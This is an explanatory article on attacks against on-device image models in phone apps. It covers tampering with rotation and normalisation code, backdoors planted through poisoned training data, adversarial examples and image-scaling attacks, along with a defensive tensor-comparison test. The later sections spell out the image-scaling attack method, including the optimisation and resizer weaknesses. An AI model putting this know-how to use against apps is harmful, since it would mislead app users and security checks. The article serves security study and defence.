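# Attacks on image models in phone apps through pre-processing and backdoors

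## How a phone turns a photograph into a prediction, and where an attacker can act

Many phone apps recognise what a photograph shows, such as a plant, a bank card or a face. They do this with an image model, a neural network whose constants (its weights) are set by training on labelled examples. The model takes in an array of numbers and outputs a score for each thing it can recognise. Some apps send the photograph to a server and run the model there. Others use an on-device model, which the phone stores and runs. This avoids a trip over the network, works offline and keeps the photograph private (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021, *Robustness of on-device Models*). But it also puts the model file on hardware the developer doesn't control, where other people can copy it, study it and sometimes replace it.

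Before the model can run, the app has to convert the photograph into the kind of array that the model saw in training, a step called pre-processing. An attacker can tamper with the pre-processing and leave the model alone, craft an image that becomes a different image when the app shrinks it (an image-scaling attack), or plant hidden behaviour in the model file. Which of these attacks is possible depends on whether the attacker can control the input image, the pre-processing or the model file.

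### The frameworks and the model file

To run a model file, an app needs a framework, a software library that reads the file and does the arithmetic. The most widely used framework on Android is Google's TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), which Google renamed LiteRT in September 2024 (9to5Google, 2024). Most security research uses the old name. The framework still uses single files ending in .tflite and still runs apps written for the older programming interface, according to *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026). More than 250,000 apps use it, by Google's own count in *Build once, run everywhere*.

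A .tflite file holds the weights and the computation graph, which lists the operations and the connections between them. It can also hold metadata, such as the class names and the values used to prepare the image. Some apps base part of their behaviour on this metadata, so it matters for security.

On iPhones the established framework is Core ML. A developer's .mlmodel file is compiled into a .mlmodelc before it runs, and an app can download the source file and compile it on the phone with the function that Apple's *compileModel(at:)* documents. In June 2026 Apple announced a newer framework, Core AI, which needs iOS 27 and uses .aimodel files. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) describes it as the official successor to Core ML. Apple's *Core ML* recommends Core AI for the latest model architectures, while Apple's *Core AI* recommends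 Core ML for decision trees and other non-neural models. Someone reviewing an iPhone app may therefore find either format.

The model file usually comes inside the app package. On Android, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found most of the models it looked for in two folders, assets and res/raw. On an iPhone, the file is in the app bundle because Apple's development tool, Xcode, packs the model and code together, as Apple explained to developers in 2017. Either kind of app can instead download its model after installation and keep it in the app's own storage. A developer can then send users a new model without releasing a new version of the app for anyone to review.

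In the sample code in Google's *Label images with a custom model on Android*, the app looks for a downloaded model under a certain name, uses it if it exists, and otherwise uses the model packaged with the app. The code does not check whether the downloaded file is the one the developer uploaded. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but a team that copies the code into a product has to add the check itself.

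### From photograph to tensor

Suppose someone picks a saved 4,032 by 3,024 pixel photograph of a red flower, and the app's model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

The app first decodes the file, unpacking a compressed format such as JPEG into a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A live camera frame arrives in a different format, often one that stores brightness separately from colour, and code has to convert it.

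Next, the app rotates the picture upright. A phone's camera sensor is mounted at a fixed angle, commonly a quarter-turn from upright, so the raw picture may be sideways. For a rear camera, Google gives the correction as the sensor's angle minus the phone's rotation, plus 360 degrees if the result is negative. With a sensor at 90 degrees and a phone held upright (0 degrees), the app must turn the picture by 90 degrees. Saved photographs often store the angle in a tag alongside the pixels, and software that ignores the tag passes the picture to the model sideways.

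The app then crops the flower photograph to its central square, which is 3,024 pixels a side, and shrinks it to 224 pixels a side. The scaling ratio (the side length before shrinking divided by the side length after) is 13.5. About 9.1 million pixels become 50,176, so each pixel that reaches the model represents about 182 in the square. An image-scaling attack exploits how the resizing code chooses or blends those 182 pixels. The ratio depends heavily on where the image came from. A camera frame of 480 by 360, the size in Google's example, has a ratio of only 1.6 after the same square crop.

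Mistakes in colour order are easy to miss because they don't crash the app. Some software lists a pixel's values as red, green, blue and some as blue, green, red, so the wrong order can turn a red flower blue in the model's input. The array layout varies too. ML Kit, Google's ready-made library for vision tasks in apps, requires a model whose input keeps each pixel's three colour values together, while the sample model in Google's LiteRT quickstart takes all the values of one colour, then all of the next. Both arrays contain 150,528 numbers, so checking the length alone won't reveal the wrong layout.

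The last step is normalisation, which maps values from 0–255 to the range the model was trained on. The TensorFlow version of MobileNet, a common network, needs values between −1 and 1, so the app divides each value by 127.5 and subtracts 1. A red value of 200 becomes 0.569. Models from torchvision, a library for the PyTorch framework, usually need a different formula, with a separate average and spread for each colour, which turns the same 200 into about 1.307. Two networks with nearly the same name can therefore need different inputs. Official documentation can also contain mistakes. The text of one version of Apple's *Image Inputs* says to multiply MobileNet's pixel values by 1/255 and subtract 1, while the code below it correctly multiplies by 1/127.5. The formula in the text produces values between −1 and 0, so the brightest white would reach the network as a mid-grey.

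The result of all this is the tensor, the array of numbers that the model receives as input.

Apps differ in whose code performs these steps. An app that calls LiteRT directly has to do nearly all of them itself. Google's quickstart fills the tensor with zeros to show that the model runs, and leaves the developer to write the pre-processing. With ML Kit, the app supplies an image and its rotation angle, and Google promises that the developer need not handle the rest.

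| Step | App that calls LiteRT directly | App that uses ML Kit with its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | App code, with the system's image functions | App code, or ML Kit if the app passes a file |
| Rotation | App code | App code gives the angle; ML Kit uses it |
| Crop and resize | App code | ML Kit, after any crop the app makes |
| Colour order | App code | ML Kit |
| Normalisation | App code | ML Kit, with values from the model file's metadata where the model takes decimal numbers |
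| Running the model | LiteRT, following the graph in the model file | ML Kit, following the graph in the model file |
| Labels and threshold | App code | ML Kit, with labels from the metadata and a threshold from the app or the metadata |

Core ML also moves some of this into the model file. According to Apple, the tools that convert a developer's network can store the normalisation in the model, and Core ML then applies it at prediction time. The settings in Apple's *MIL Input Types* default to a scale of 1 and no offset, so if the developer forgets to set them and the network does not normalise its own input, it receives raw values from 0 to 255. Cropping and resizing are set outside the file, through options such as those in Apple's *MLFeatureValue.ImageOption*. In a Core AI app, code can read the width, height and pixel format that the model needs and must then supply a matching image,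 according to Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI*. An image can match in size and format and still be wrong, for example if a square photograph is rotated by 90 degrees.

Using a library prevents many accidental mistakes but protects much less against someone who rewrites the app. In ML Kit's bundled form, the library is part of the app package, so an attacker can alter it as easily as the developer's own code. In the other form, the phone downloads the image-labelling code through Google Play services, but the app still supplies the picture and the angle, and an attacker can change either without modifying the library.

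### From tensor to result

The framework then runs the operations in the computation graph one after another. For the MobileNet model in the LiteRT quickstart, the output is 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A list of labels matches each score's position to a class name, such as position 985 to "daisy". The list may be in the app's code or in the model's metadata. Someone who edits it can make the app give wrong answers even if the network is sound.

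The app then decides which scores count. An app using ML Kit can set a confidence threshold, and Google's example uses 0.5. If the app sets none, Google says, ML Kit uses the threshold in the model's metadata, or 0.0 if the metadata has none. A threshold of 0.0 lets through even the weakest guesses, up to ten labels by default. Ordinary code then acts on the result by showing a name, raising an alarm or unlocking an account. An attacker who can rewrite this code can ignore the model and write in any result. A backdoor is less direct, but an attacker may prefer it because it can survive testing.

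### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that leaves a model normal on ordinary inputs and gives an attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. The trigger may be an object in the scene, a pattern such as a small square, or a pixel change too faint to see. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with a security camera that looks for weapons. An attacker replaces its model, the camera works as before, and then a trigger appears in view and the camera labels a rifle as a cellular telephone. (This is an imagined case, which they use to explain the threat.)

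The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data: the attacker adds images that contain the trigger and labels them with the chosen class. Training then makes two sums small at once,

$$L=\sum_i \ell\big(F(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq c}\ell\big(F(x_j\oplus t),c\big)$$

where *F* is the model, ℓ measures how wrong an answer is, *x* is an image with true label *y*, *t* is the trigger, ⊕ means adding the trigger to the image, and *c* is the class the attacker wants. The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and the second teaches it to answer *c* whenever the trigger is there. Other methods edit the weights directly or add operations to the graph.

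Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's chosen class is "telephone". If the clean model labels 920 images correctly and the backdoored model labels 912 correctly, benign accuracy falls from 92.0% to 91.2%. The trigger is then added to the 900 images that do not show telephones. If the backdoored model labels 855 of them "telephone", the attack success rate is 855/900, or 95%.

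A normal accuracy test is close to useless for finding this backdoor, because the fall of 0.8 points is small enough to come from the choice of test images alone. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The second count leaves out the 100 telephone images because a clean model would call most of them telephones anyway. Including them would give the clean model an attack success rate of about 9%. When interpreting a reported rate, it helps to know whether the researchers left out the target class and how often the clean model gives the target answer on the same triggered images.

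An adversarial example also causes a wrong answer, but without any change to the model. The attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and uses the model's weights to calculate how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would affect the error. Shifting every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the error produces an image that looks the same to a person but that the model misclassifies. This weakness is a by-product of ordinary training, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately, with a trigger chosen in advance.

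Attackers can make adversarial examples more easily for on-device models because they can often read the weights. Huang and colleagues attacked ten models from Android apps by finding the public model each was derived from and using it to compute the pixel changes. The attack worked to some degree on all ten, but the models misclassified only 23% of the altered images. It was more than three times as successful as an attack made without knowing the parent model.

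The distinction matters because the defences differ. Comparing the model file with the developer's original shows whether someone has replaced the model. It cannot detect an adversarial example, which leaves the file intact, or a backdoor that was already in the original.

### Four attacker positions

Most disagreements about whether an attack is realistic are about what the attacker can access, so the four positions below have short names.

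| Position | What this person can change | What stays out of reach | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image supplier: supplies only an image | The image file, or the scene in front of the camera | App code, model file, settings | Anyone whose app reads that image |
| Model supplier: supplies the pre-trained model or its training data | With the model: weights, graph and metadata. With the data: only the examples and their labels | The app's own code, and what the developer does to the model afterwards | Every user of the official app |
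| Repackager: alters the app and redistributes it | Everything in the package, including pre-processing code, model, labels and threshold | The developer's signature, and copies from the official store | People who install the altered copy |
| Phone controller: controls the phone | All of the above on that phone, plus camera frames, memory and the final result | Other phones, and the developer's servers | Whoever relies on that phone's answer |

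An attacker who supplies the image can use an adversarial example or an image-scaling attack, or trigger a backdoor that someone else planted. If the attacker supplies a file, they control every pixel. If they put a printed picture or a sticker in front of the camera, the change has to survive the lens, the lighting and the distance, and a faint pixel pattern may well not. The first thing to check in a paper that reports success with invisible triggers is whether the images passed through a real camera.

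The model supplier is in a strong position to attack, because few app developers train a network from scratch. Huang and colleagues collected 267 TFLite models from image-related apps on Google Play and set aside 182 that were identical to others. Of the remaining 85, 52 were more than 80% similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public store of pre-trained networks. 43 of the 85 also shared more than 40% of their weights with a public model, which is hard to explain unless the developers started from it, whereas similar structure alone could be coincidence. The figures date from 2021 and don't show whether any of those public models was malicious. A backdoor in a popular one could still reach many apps, each with a valid signature, if it survived whatever the developer did next, such as further training or quantisation (storing the numbers at lower precision). Anyone who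 can overwrite the model that an app downloads is in the same position as the supplier, except that their backdoor wouldn't have to survive later changes by the developer.

*Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about neural networks. This attacker takes a published app, changes only the code that prepares the image, and offers the altered app in a third-party store, where checks are often weak. The attacker described by Wei and colleagues also gets apps from a market, but retrains the model and replaces the original with the retrained version. The main limit on both attacks is that victims must run the altered app.

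A security review needs to consider attacks by whoever controls the phone when the prediction protects someone else. A phone's owner gains nothing by fooling an app that identifies flowers. But if a bank relies on an app to match a face to an identity card, the owner may be the attacker, and no check that runs only on that phone can prove that the result is genuine.

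## Checking the app's rotation, resizing and normalisation code

Someone who repackages an app can make its image model fail by changing a single number, such as the angle by which the app rotates each picture. Sang and colleagues tried this kind of change on real Android apps. The change does not alter the model file, so a review that checks only the model can miss the problem.

### Changing the angle, height or width

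Sang and colleagues first analysed 394 apps from earlier studies to learn what apps usually do to an image. They found three common steps: resizing (for example, to 480 by 360 pixels), rotating by a multiple of 90 degrees, and dividing colour values by 255. They then downloaded 1,046 apps from image-related categories on Google Play and found TFLite in 517. Of these, 320 used ML Kit, and the researchers managed to insert altered code into 261 of the 320 (81.56%).

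The altered code gives ML Kit wrong values for the picture's height, width or rotation angle. A wrong angle turns an upright face on its side, and face detectors tend to miss it because they are trained mostly on upright faces. Sang and colleagues made this change to two published apps, one that detects faces and one that separates a person from the background of a selfie, and neither feature worked afterwards.

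A picture's height and width affect latency, the wait for a result. A picture of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels has about 71 times as many pixels as one of 480 by 360, so the phone has more work to do. Sang and colleagues found that face detection took longer as the height and width grew. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026), a study of models on a small device, reports that cutting the model's input from 224 to 80 pixels a side saved 46.2% with the pre-processing of a deployed device, but only 13.5% with pre-processing done offline. The difference suggests how much of such a delay can arise outside the model.

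A wrong size can also distort the image. Software uses the width of a raw camera frame to find where each row of pixels ends, so a wrong width shifts every row and slants the image. Sang and colleagues write that changes in size also affect accuracy, but the failures they show come from rotation.

### What the 81.56% counts

The figure counts apps into which the researchers could insert altered code, whether or not those apps then gave wrong results. Sang and colleagues also tried out a random selection of the altered apps and report that most no longer worked normally, but they do not say how many they tried or how many failed. Some apps would not install after the change, and it is unclear whether the 261 include them.

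The 261 apps in the denominator are about half of the TFLite apps the researchers found, because they left out the 197 that did not use ML Kit. Among the ML Kit apps, 90.32% used face detection. The results are therefore weak evidence about an app that runs its own plant or product classifier directly through LiteRT.

The researchers measured latency on their test phone, using Google's sample code for face detection. They chose the sample so that differences between apps would not distort the timing, which is sensible, but it means that nobody has measured the delay in a published app. Sang and colleagues list normalisation among the common steps but never attack it. ML Kit normalises images inside the library, after their code acts, but in an app that calls LiteRT directly, the step could be changed in the same way.

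There is an obvious objection to the whole attack: a repackager can simply write in any result, so why bother with the angle? Sang and colleagues answer that their attacker needs no knowledge of the model. They add that name obfuscation, which replaces the names in an app's code with meaningless ones, does not stop the attack, because it leaves Android's own function names and the stored values readable. (Strong encryption did stop them. They worked only on apps with simple encryption or none.)

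The attack needs no knowledge of the model, which is an advantage over retraining it but not over overwriting its result, which Sang and colleagues suggest as future work. The attack does offer concealment, because the app still runs, the model file still matches the developer's original, and the failure looks like poor software. However, the attacker gives up control over the answer. A face rotated sideways usually isn't detected, which could disable a safety feature but is unlikely to make an app mistake one chosen person for another.

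### Wrong normalisation and swapped colours

Developers get normalisation wrong easily because several formulas are in wide use and all of them produce plausible numbers.

| Formula | Black (0) | Red value of 200 | Full brightness (255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 255 | 0 | 0.784 | 1 |
| Divide by 127.5, then subtract 1 | −1 | 0.569 | 1 |
| Divide by 255, subtract 0.485, then divide by 0.229 | −2.118 | 1.307 | 2.249 |

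The last row uses ImageNet's average and spread for red, but other popular networks have different requirements. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) notes that VGG takes the colours in the order blue, green, red, and that DenseNet takes values between 0 and 1. A wrong range or colour order causes no error message.

Suppose a network that learned from values between −1 and 1 receives values between 0 and 1. Each correct value *x* then arrives as (*x* + 1)/2. The first layer multiplies the values in a small patch of the image by its weights *w* and adds a constant *b*, so its result becomes

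$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i+1}{2}+b=\frac12\sum_i w_i x_i+\frac12\sum_i w_i+b$$

The part of the layer's output that depends on the picture has halved, and a constant unrelated to the picture has been added. Every later layer then works with numbers unlike those in training. To a person, the equivalent picture would look washed out, with black turned to mid-grey and white unchanged. Recognition still appears to work to some extent, as Qiu and colleagues point out, so a developer who tries a few clear photographs may not notice the mistake.

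Normalising twice is worse. Osei, Osei and Asobavire (2026), in *Learning from waste*, describe accidentally dividing pixel values by 255 as well as applying MobileNetV2's own normalisation while training a MobileNetV2 model to sort rubbish. If the division comes first, every value ends up between −1 and −0.992, which is almost pure black. In the other order, every value falls within 0.004 of mid-grey. They found the mistake by inspecting the pre-processed values and report that it had reduced the model's performance, but not by how much.

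Swapping the red and blue channels changes a pixel of (200, 30, 40) to (40, 30, 200) but leaves every edge and shape in place. A network that relies mainly on shape may therefore still recognise a bicycle, while one that relies on colour will struggle to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

### Bugs that look like attacks

All of these faults also occur without an attacker. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) collected 304 real faults from Stack Overflow and GitHub, where programmers discuss and share code, and sorted their symptoms into 23 categories. The study covers only reported faults, so we can't use it to estimate what share of published apps have one.

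To measure the effect of such faults, Qiu and colleagues ran well-known image classifiers in an Android app, fed them test images from storage instead of the camera, and introduced one fault at a time. A different resizing function changed accuracy by 1–3%. Swapped colours lowered it by 7–19%, and the wrong normalisation range by up to 20%. Turning the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21–39%, even though most of these models had been trained on altered copies of the images, such as rotated and flipped ones. So rotation, the value that Sang and colleagues changed, also causes the largest loss when a developer gets it wrong by accident. The losses were smaller for models that locate objects in a picture, at up to 4% for wrong colours or normalisation and only 0.1% for a different resizing function.

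Resizing faults deserve more attention than the 1–3% suggests, because they are hard to see and some tasks depend on exact shape. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared two ways of fitting ultrasound images to a model that measures a baby's head. With the same images and trained models, the average error was 49.45 mm when the images were stretched to fit and 16.59 mm when they were padded to keep their shape. Stretching made the measurement too small in every case, because squeezing a head along one axis makes the fitted ellipse smaller. The effect is milder in ordinary classification. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, found that squashing images instead of using the standard resize and crop lowered accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the drop from storing the model as 8-bit integers.

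Even two functions with the same name can give different results. *SysNoise* (2023) compared models under different image decoders and resizing functions. A ResNet-50 network trained with the bilinear resizing of Pillow, an image library for Python, scored 76.6% when tested with the same function. It scored 75.3% with the bilinear resizing of another library, OpenCV, and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. Scores fell further for small networks of the kind that phones run. For the standard MobileNetV2, changing the decoder lowered the score by 1.39 points on average, and changing the resizing function lowered it by 1.48 on average and 2.43 at worst.

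Phones also add variation. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room, photographed the same pictures with each, and ran one MobileNetV2 model on the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, the model was right with at least one phone's photograph and wrong with another's. Most of the difference came from how each phone processes and compresses its photographs. Two shots of a water bottle, taken about a second apart on the same phone, also produced different labels, "bubble" and "water bottle".

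A wrong label on one phone is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a normal accuracy score does little to rule out a problem. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) uses the results of Cidon and colleagues to argue that a team should treat the whole input path as part of the system that runs the model, and test it accordingly. The most direct test is to inspect the numbers that reach the model.

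### The reference-tensor test: images and reference

The reference-tensor test runs a fixed image through both the app and the training code and compares the two resulting tensors. Qiu and colleagues' tool, ML-EXray, works on the same principle. It records what happens inside the app, runs the same data through a pipeline known to be correct, and looks for the first point where the two differ.

First, someone who worked on the model should produce the reference by running the test images through the pre-processing that the team used to evaluate it and saving the results. The training version is unsuitable if it crops or flips images at random. The app team should not write its own reference from memory. Qiu and colleagues warn that app developers often have to do this and then build the same wrong assumption into both the app and the reference.

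Each test image should make certain faults easy to see.

| Test image | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Flat colour (red 200, green 100, blue 50), already at the model's input size | Wrong normalisation, colour order or array layout |
| Square with a different colour in each quarter and a letter F in one | Rotation and mirroring |
| Wide picture with a circle in the middle and a coloured band at each end | Squashing or padding instead of cropping |
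| Large photograph with fine detail, such as fabric or print | A different resizing method |
| Photograph with a rotation tag, saved as a JPEG | An ignored tag, a different decoder |
| Recorded camera frame in the camera's own format | Faulty colour conversion |

Some test images cannot reveal certain errors in this code. Both of the first two normalisation formulas convert white to 1, so a white square cannot distinguish them. A grey image looks the same when its colour channels are swapped, and a symmetrical image can look the same after rotation.

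Apart from the JPEG and the camera frame, the files should be PNGs, which store pixels without loss. Cidon and colleagues ran the same stored pictures on five phones and found that two of them decoded JPEGs differently from the other three, which made 0.64% of predictions unstable. The instability disappeared with PNG files. A team that tests with PNGs first can rule out the decoder, then use the JPEG to measure the decoder's effect.

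### Where to record the tensor

In an app that calls LiteRT directly, the right place to record the model's input is immediately before the call that runs the model, after the last change to the array. One recording there is enough to detect a fault. To find its cause, the developer also records the image after decoding, after rotation and after resizing. Qiu and colleagues report that a pre-processing check takes four lines of code with ML-EXray instead of about 25, and that recording adds up to 3 milliseconds per frame.

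An app that uses ML Kit never handles the tensor, so the developer records the image, height, width and angle that the app passes to it, then compares the final scores with those from the reference. In a Core ML app, the developer records the image that goes into the model and separately checks any scale and offset stored in the model file.

The test should run on the release build, since a debug build can differ from what users install. It should cover every route a picture can take to the model: the photo library, the rear camera and the front camera, with the phone held upright and sideways. A rotation error can affect one route and not the others. For the camera routes, the test uses a recorded frame, because two live frames are never identical.

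### Setting the tolerances

The shape and number type of the two tensors must match exactly. The values need a small tolerance, and a convenient unit for it is one brightness level out of 255. One level equals 0.0039 when the range is 0 to 1, 0.0078 when the range is −1 to 1, and 0.017 for red under the ImageNet formula. If the model takes 8-bit integers, both tensors have to be on the same scale before the comparison.

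The studies above measured accuracy and predictions, so they don't supply a pass mark for tensors. Reasonable starting points are:

- for the flat image, a difference of no more than 0.0001, because only the rounding of decimals should separate the two
- for PNG photographs with the same resizing method, one brightness level at any pixel
- for JPEGs and camera frames, slightly more than the largest difference between several phones running a build that the team trusts

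Both the largest and the average difference are worth recording, because a different resizing method changes mostly edges, and the average can stay low while a few pixels are far off. Serious faults exceed any sensible limit. For example, scaling pixel values to 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 moves black by 1.0, which is more than 127 brightness levels.

If the phone has no resizing function that matches the one used in training, the team can run its accuracy test on tensors from the app and decide whether the loss is acceptable, or retrain. *SysNoise* tried choosing the resizing function at random during training. The resulting ResNet-50's lowest score across six functions was 75.8%, compared with a lowest score of 72.1% for the network trained only with Pillow's bilinear method.

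Comparing only labels would be simpler but much less sensitive, since a washed-out picture of a dog often still gets the label "dog". It can also raise false alarms, because the same model can give different labels on different devices. Shin ran one 8-bit model on several embedded boards and a desktop processor, and pairs of devices with different integer arithmetic code gave matching labels for 958 to 965 of 1,000 images. With the full-precision version, the labels matched for all 1,000. If two tensors match but the labels differ, the cause lies after pre-processing.

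### How each fault shows

| Fault | What the comparison shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or mirroring | Same minimum, maximum and average, but values in the wrong places | Turn or flip the app's tensor until it matches |
| Red and blue swapped | On the flat image, the first and third colours have changed places | Swap them back |
| Wrong array layout | Right number of values, but the flat image gives a repeating pattern instead of three constant blocks, or the reverse | Rearrange the array |
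| Wrong normalisation | App values plotted against reference values form a straight line with the wrong slope or offset | Recalculate with the other common formulas |
| Squashing instead of cropping | The circle is an oval and the end bands are visible | Squash the reference image and compare again |
| Different resizing method | The flat image matches; photographs differ along edges and in fine detail | Try other resizing functions on the reference side |
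| Different JPEG decoder | Small differences that vanish when the same picture is a PNG | Compare the decoded pixels |

The straight line in the normalisation row often shows the exact mistake. If the reference runs from −1 to 1 and the app's values run from 0 to 1, the slope and offset are both 0.5. The flat image's red value should be 0.569, but the app then produces (0.569 + 1)/2, or 0.784. A slope of about 0.004 means that the app has divided by 255 one extra time.

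The ImageNet formula uses a different average and spread for each colour, so a tester checking for swapped colours has to undo the normalisation before swapping them back. For example, a red value of 200 in the blue position gets blue's average and spread (0.406 and 0.225) and becomes 1.681 instead of 1.307, so swapping the finished array back won't produce a match.

A matching tensor does not rule out the latency attack, because an app can enlarge a picture needlessly and still produce the right tensor by shrinking it afterwards. The test should also log the picture's height and width at each step and how long each step takes.

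A difference between the tensors can come from a bug or from tampering, and the values alone don't show which. To find out, the tester can install the official release of the same version on the same phone and repeat the test. If the official release produces the same wrong tensor, the fault was there before publication and is most likely a bug. If only the suspect copy produces it, someone has probably altered that copy, and checking its signature can confirm this.

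### What the test misses

A test with stored images bypasses the lens, the sensor and the phone's own image processing. Cidon and colleagues found that processing the same raw photographs with two different programs made about 14% of the predictions unstable, as large an effect as changing phones. Testing how these differences affect the model's predictions requires photographs from real phones.

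Comparing the two tensors also misses a mistake in the training code if the app repeats it, because the tensors agree. The app may even have to repeat the mistake, since the model learned from the faulty images. The flat image helps find such mistakes because its expected values are easy to calculate by hand and compare with the network's documentation.

The developer's test does not cover copies of the app that someone alters later. A repackager can remove the test, or write code that prepares the known test images correctly and corrupts others, so protection after release depends on signature checks and attestation. Because the test checks only the model's input, it also cannot detect a backdoor in the model, an edited label list or a changed threshold.

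Comparing the app's tensor with the training code's will not reveal an image-scaling attack, because both programs can shrink the crafted photograph correctly and produce the same tensor.

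## How a crafted image changes when it is shrunk

An image-scaling attack requires control of only the picture file. The attacker alters a small share of the pixels in a large image, choosing those that the resizing code will read. A person who opens the file sees the original picture, but the model receives a different one. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack with a picture of a sheep that turns into a picture of a wolf when software shrinks it from 672 by 224 pixels to 224 by 224.

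The model correctly answers "wolf" because the shrunken image it receives is a picture of a wolf. A model that resists adversarial examples is therefore no safer. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must know the app's resizing method and the size to which it shrinks images.

The attack matters when a person views the same file that a model processes, and someone relies on both getting the same picture. If nobody looks at the file, the attacker could just send the wolf picture. A person might check training pictures by eye, or open a picture from a stranger and then pass it to an app. Xiao and colleagues also suggest that a banned picture could get past an automatic content filter and then appear when a browser shrinks it on a particular phone.

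### Finding the smallest change

Call the original picture *S* (the source), the picture that the model should receive *T* (the target), and the change to the source Δ. The attacker looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le S+\Delta\le 255$$

The quantity on the left is the sum of the squared pixel changes, a rough measure of how visible the alteration is. The first condition requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within ε of the target. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The second condition keeps every value between 0 and 255, the range an 8-bit image can store.

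For a picture of 2,016 by 2,016 pixels, this means about 4.1 million unknowns for each colour. Xiao and colleagues make the problem manageable by using the fact that common resizers shrink an image in one direction and then in the other. The whole operation is then two matrix multiplications,

$$\mathrm{scale}(X)=L\,X\,R$$

where *L* holds the weights for combining rows and *R* the weights for combining columns. The attacker can now solve for one column or row at a time. If the target is 224 by 224, that makes 224 columns and 2,016 rows, each with only 2,016 unknowns, at the cost of a little precision.

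The weights can be found in the library's source code or measured by taking a black image with a white diagonal and shrinking it in one direction only. The brightness of each output pixel then shows how much weight the resizer gave to each row. TensorFlow's documentation includes an example of this, with five rows shrunk to three. The first output row is two-thirds of row 1 and one-third of row 2, the second is row 3 alone, and the third is one-third of row 4 and two-thirds of row 5. A developer can use the same measurement to find which pixels their own resizer ignores.

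### An example with nine pixels

Suppose a resizer shrinks a row of nine light grey pixels to three by copying the middle pixel of each group of three. The attacker wants the result to be dark, light, dark.

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200 |
| Crafted row | 200, **20**, 200 | 200, 200, 200 | 200, **20**, 200 |
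| Crafted row, shrunk by copying the middle pixel | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Crafted row, shrunk by averaging each group | 140 | 200 | 140 |

Changing two pixels is enough to attack the resizer that copies pixels, but the resizer that averages them produces 140, because (200 + 20 + 200)/3 = 140. For the average to be 20, the three pixels must add up to 60. Changing only the middle pixel would require a value of −340, but pixel values can't be negative. The smallest change that works sets all three pixels to 20, which leaves visible dark patches in the full-size picture.

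### Why many resizers read so few pixels

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to this difference between resizers. For each output pixel, a resizer places a small window over the large image and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it. It then moves the window along by a distance equal to the scaling ratio. If the window is narrower than that distance, the pixels between one window and the next have no effect on the result. With a window σ pixels wide and a scaling ratio β, the share of the image that counts is at most

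$$r\le\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

In the source code of OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, the window of original pixels used to compute each new pixel is 1 pixel wide for nearest-neighbour resizing, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic, however large the original image is. The share of original pixels that affect the shrunk image therefore falls with the square of the ratio of original to shrunk size, so an attacker can reduce it by supplying a larger image.

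The underlying effect is aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart can show a pattern that the original doesn't appear to contain. Anti-aliasing prevents this by widening the window in proportion to the scaling ratio. Pillow does this for every method except nearest-neighbour. Area averaging, which all three libraries offer, also reads every pixel and weights them all equally.

### Shrinking 2,016 pixels to 224

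A 2,016 × 2,016 image shrunk to 224 × 224 has a scaling ratio of 9 per side, so each output pixel stands for 81 pixels of the original.

| Method | Most pixels read for each output pixel | Share of the picture | What OpenCV reads at exactly this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1.2% | 1 |
| Bilinear without anti-aliasing | 4 | 4.9% | 1 |
| Bicubic without anti-aliasing | 16 | 19.8% | 1 |
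| Area averaging | 81 | 100% | 81 |

The last column differs from the second because of where the windows fall. OpenCV centres the window for output pixel *p*, counting from 0, at position (*p* + 0.5) × 9 − 0.5, or 9*p* + 4. This is always a whole number, so the window is centred exactly on one pixel and the neighbouring pixels have a weight of zero. Quiring and colleagues found that this happens at every odd whole-number ratio. At a ratio of 8, the centre falls halfway between two pixels, so bilinear reads 4 pixels in 64 and bicubic reads 16.

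An attacker who chooses the image's size can enlarge it so that the shrinking ratio is an odd whole number, which makes bicubic resizing behave like nearest-neighbour. In the TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined, this happened at every whole-number ratio because TensorFlow placed its windows differently. The five-row example in TensorFlow's current documentation fits OpenCV's formula, so newer versions should be affected only at odd ratios.

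The changes are hard to see because they affect a small fraction of the pixels, spread across the picture. If the resizer reads 1 pixel in 81 and the attacker changes each of those by 100 levels, the average change over the whole picture is about 1.2 levels.

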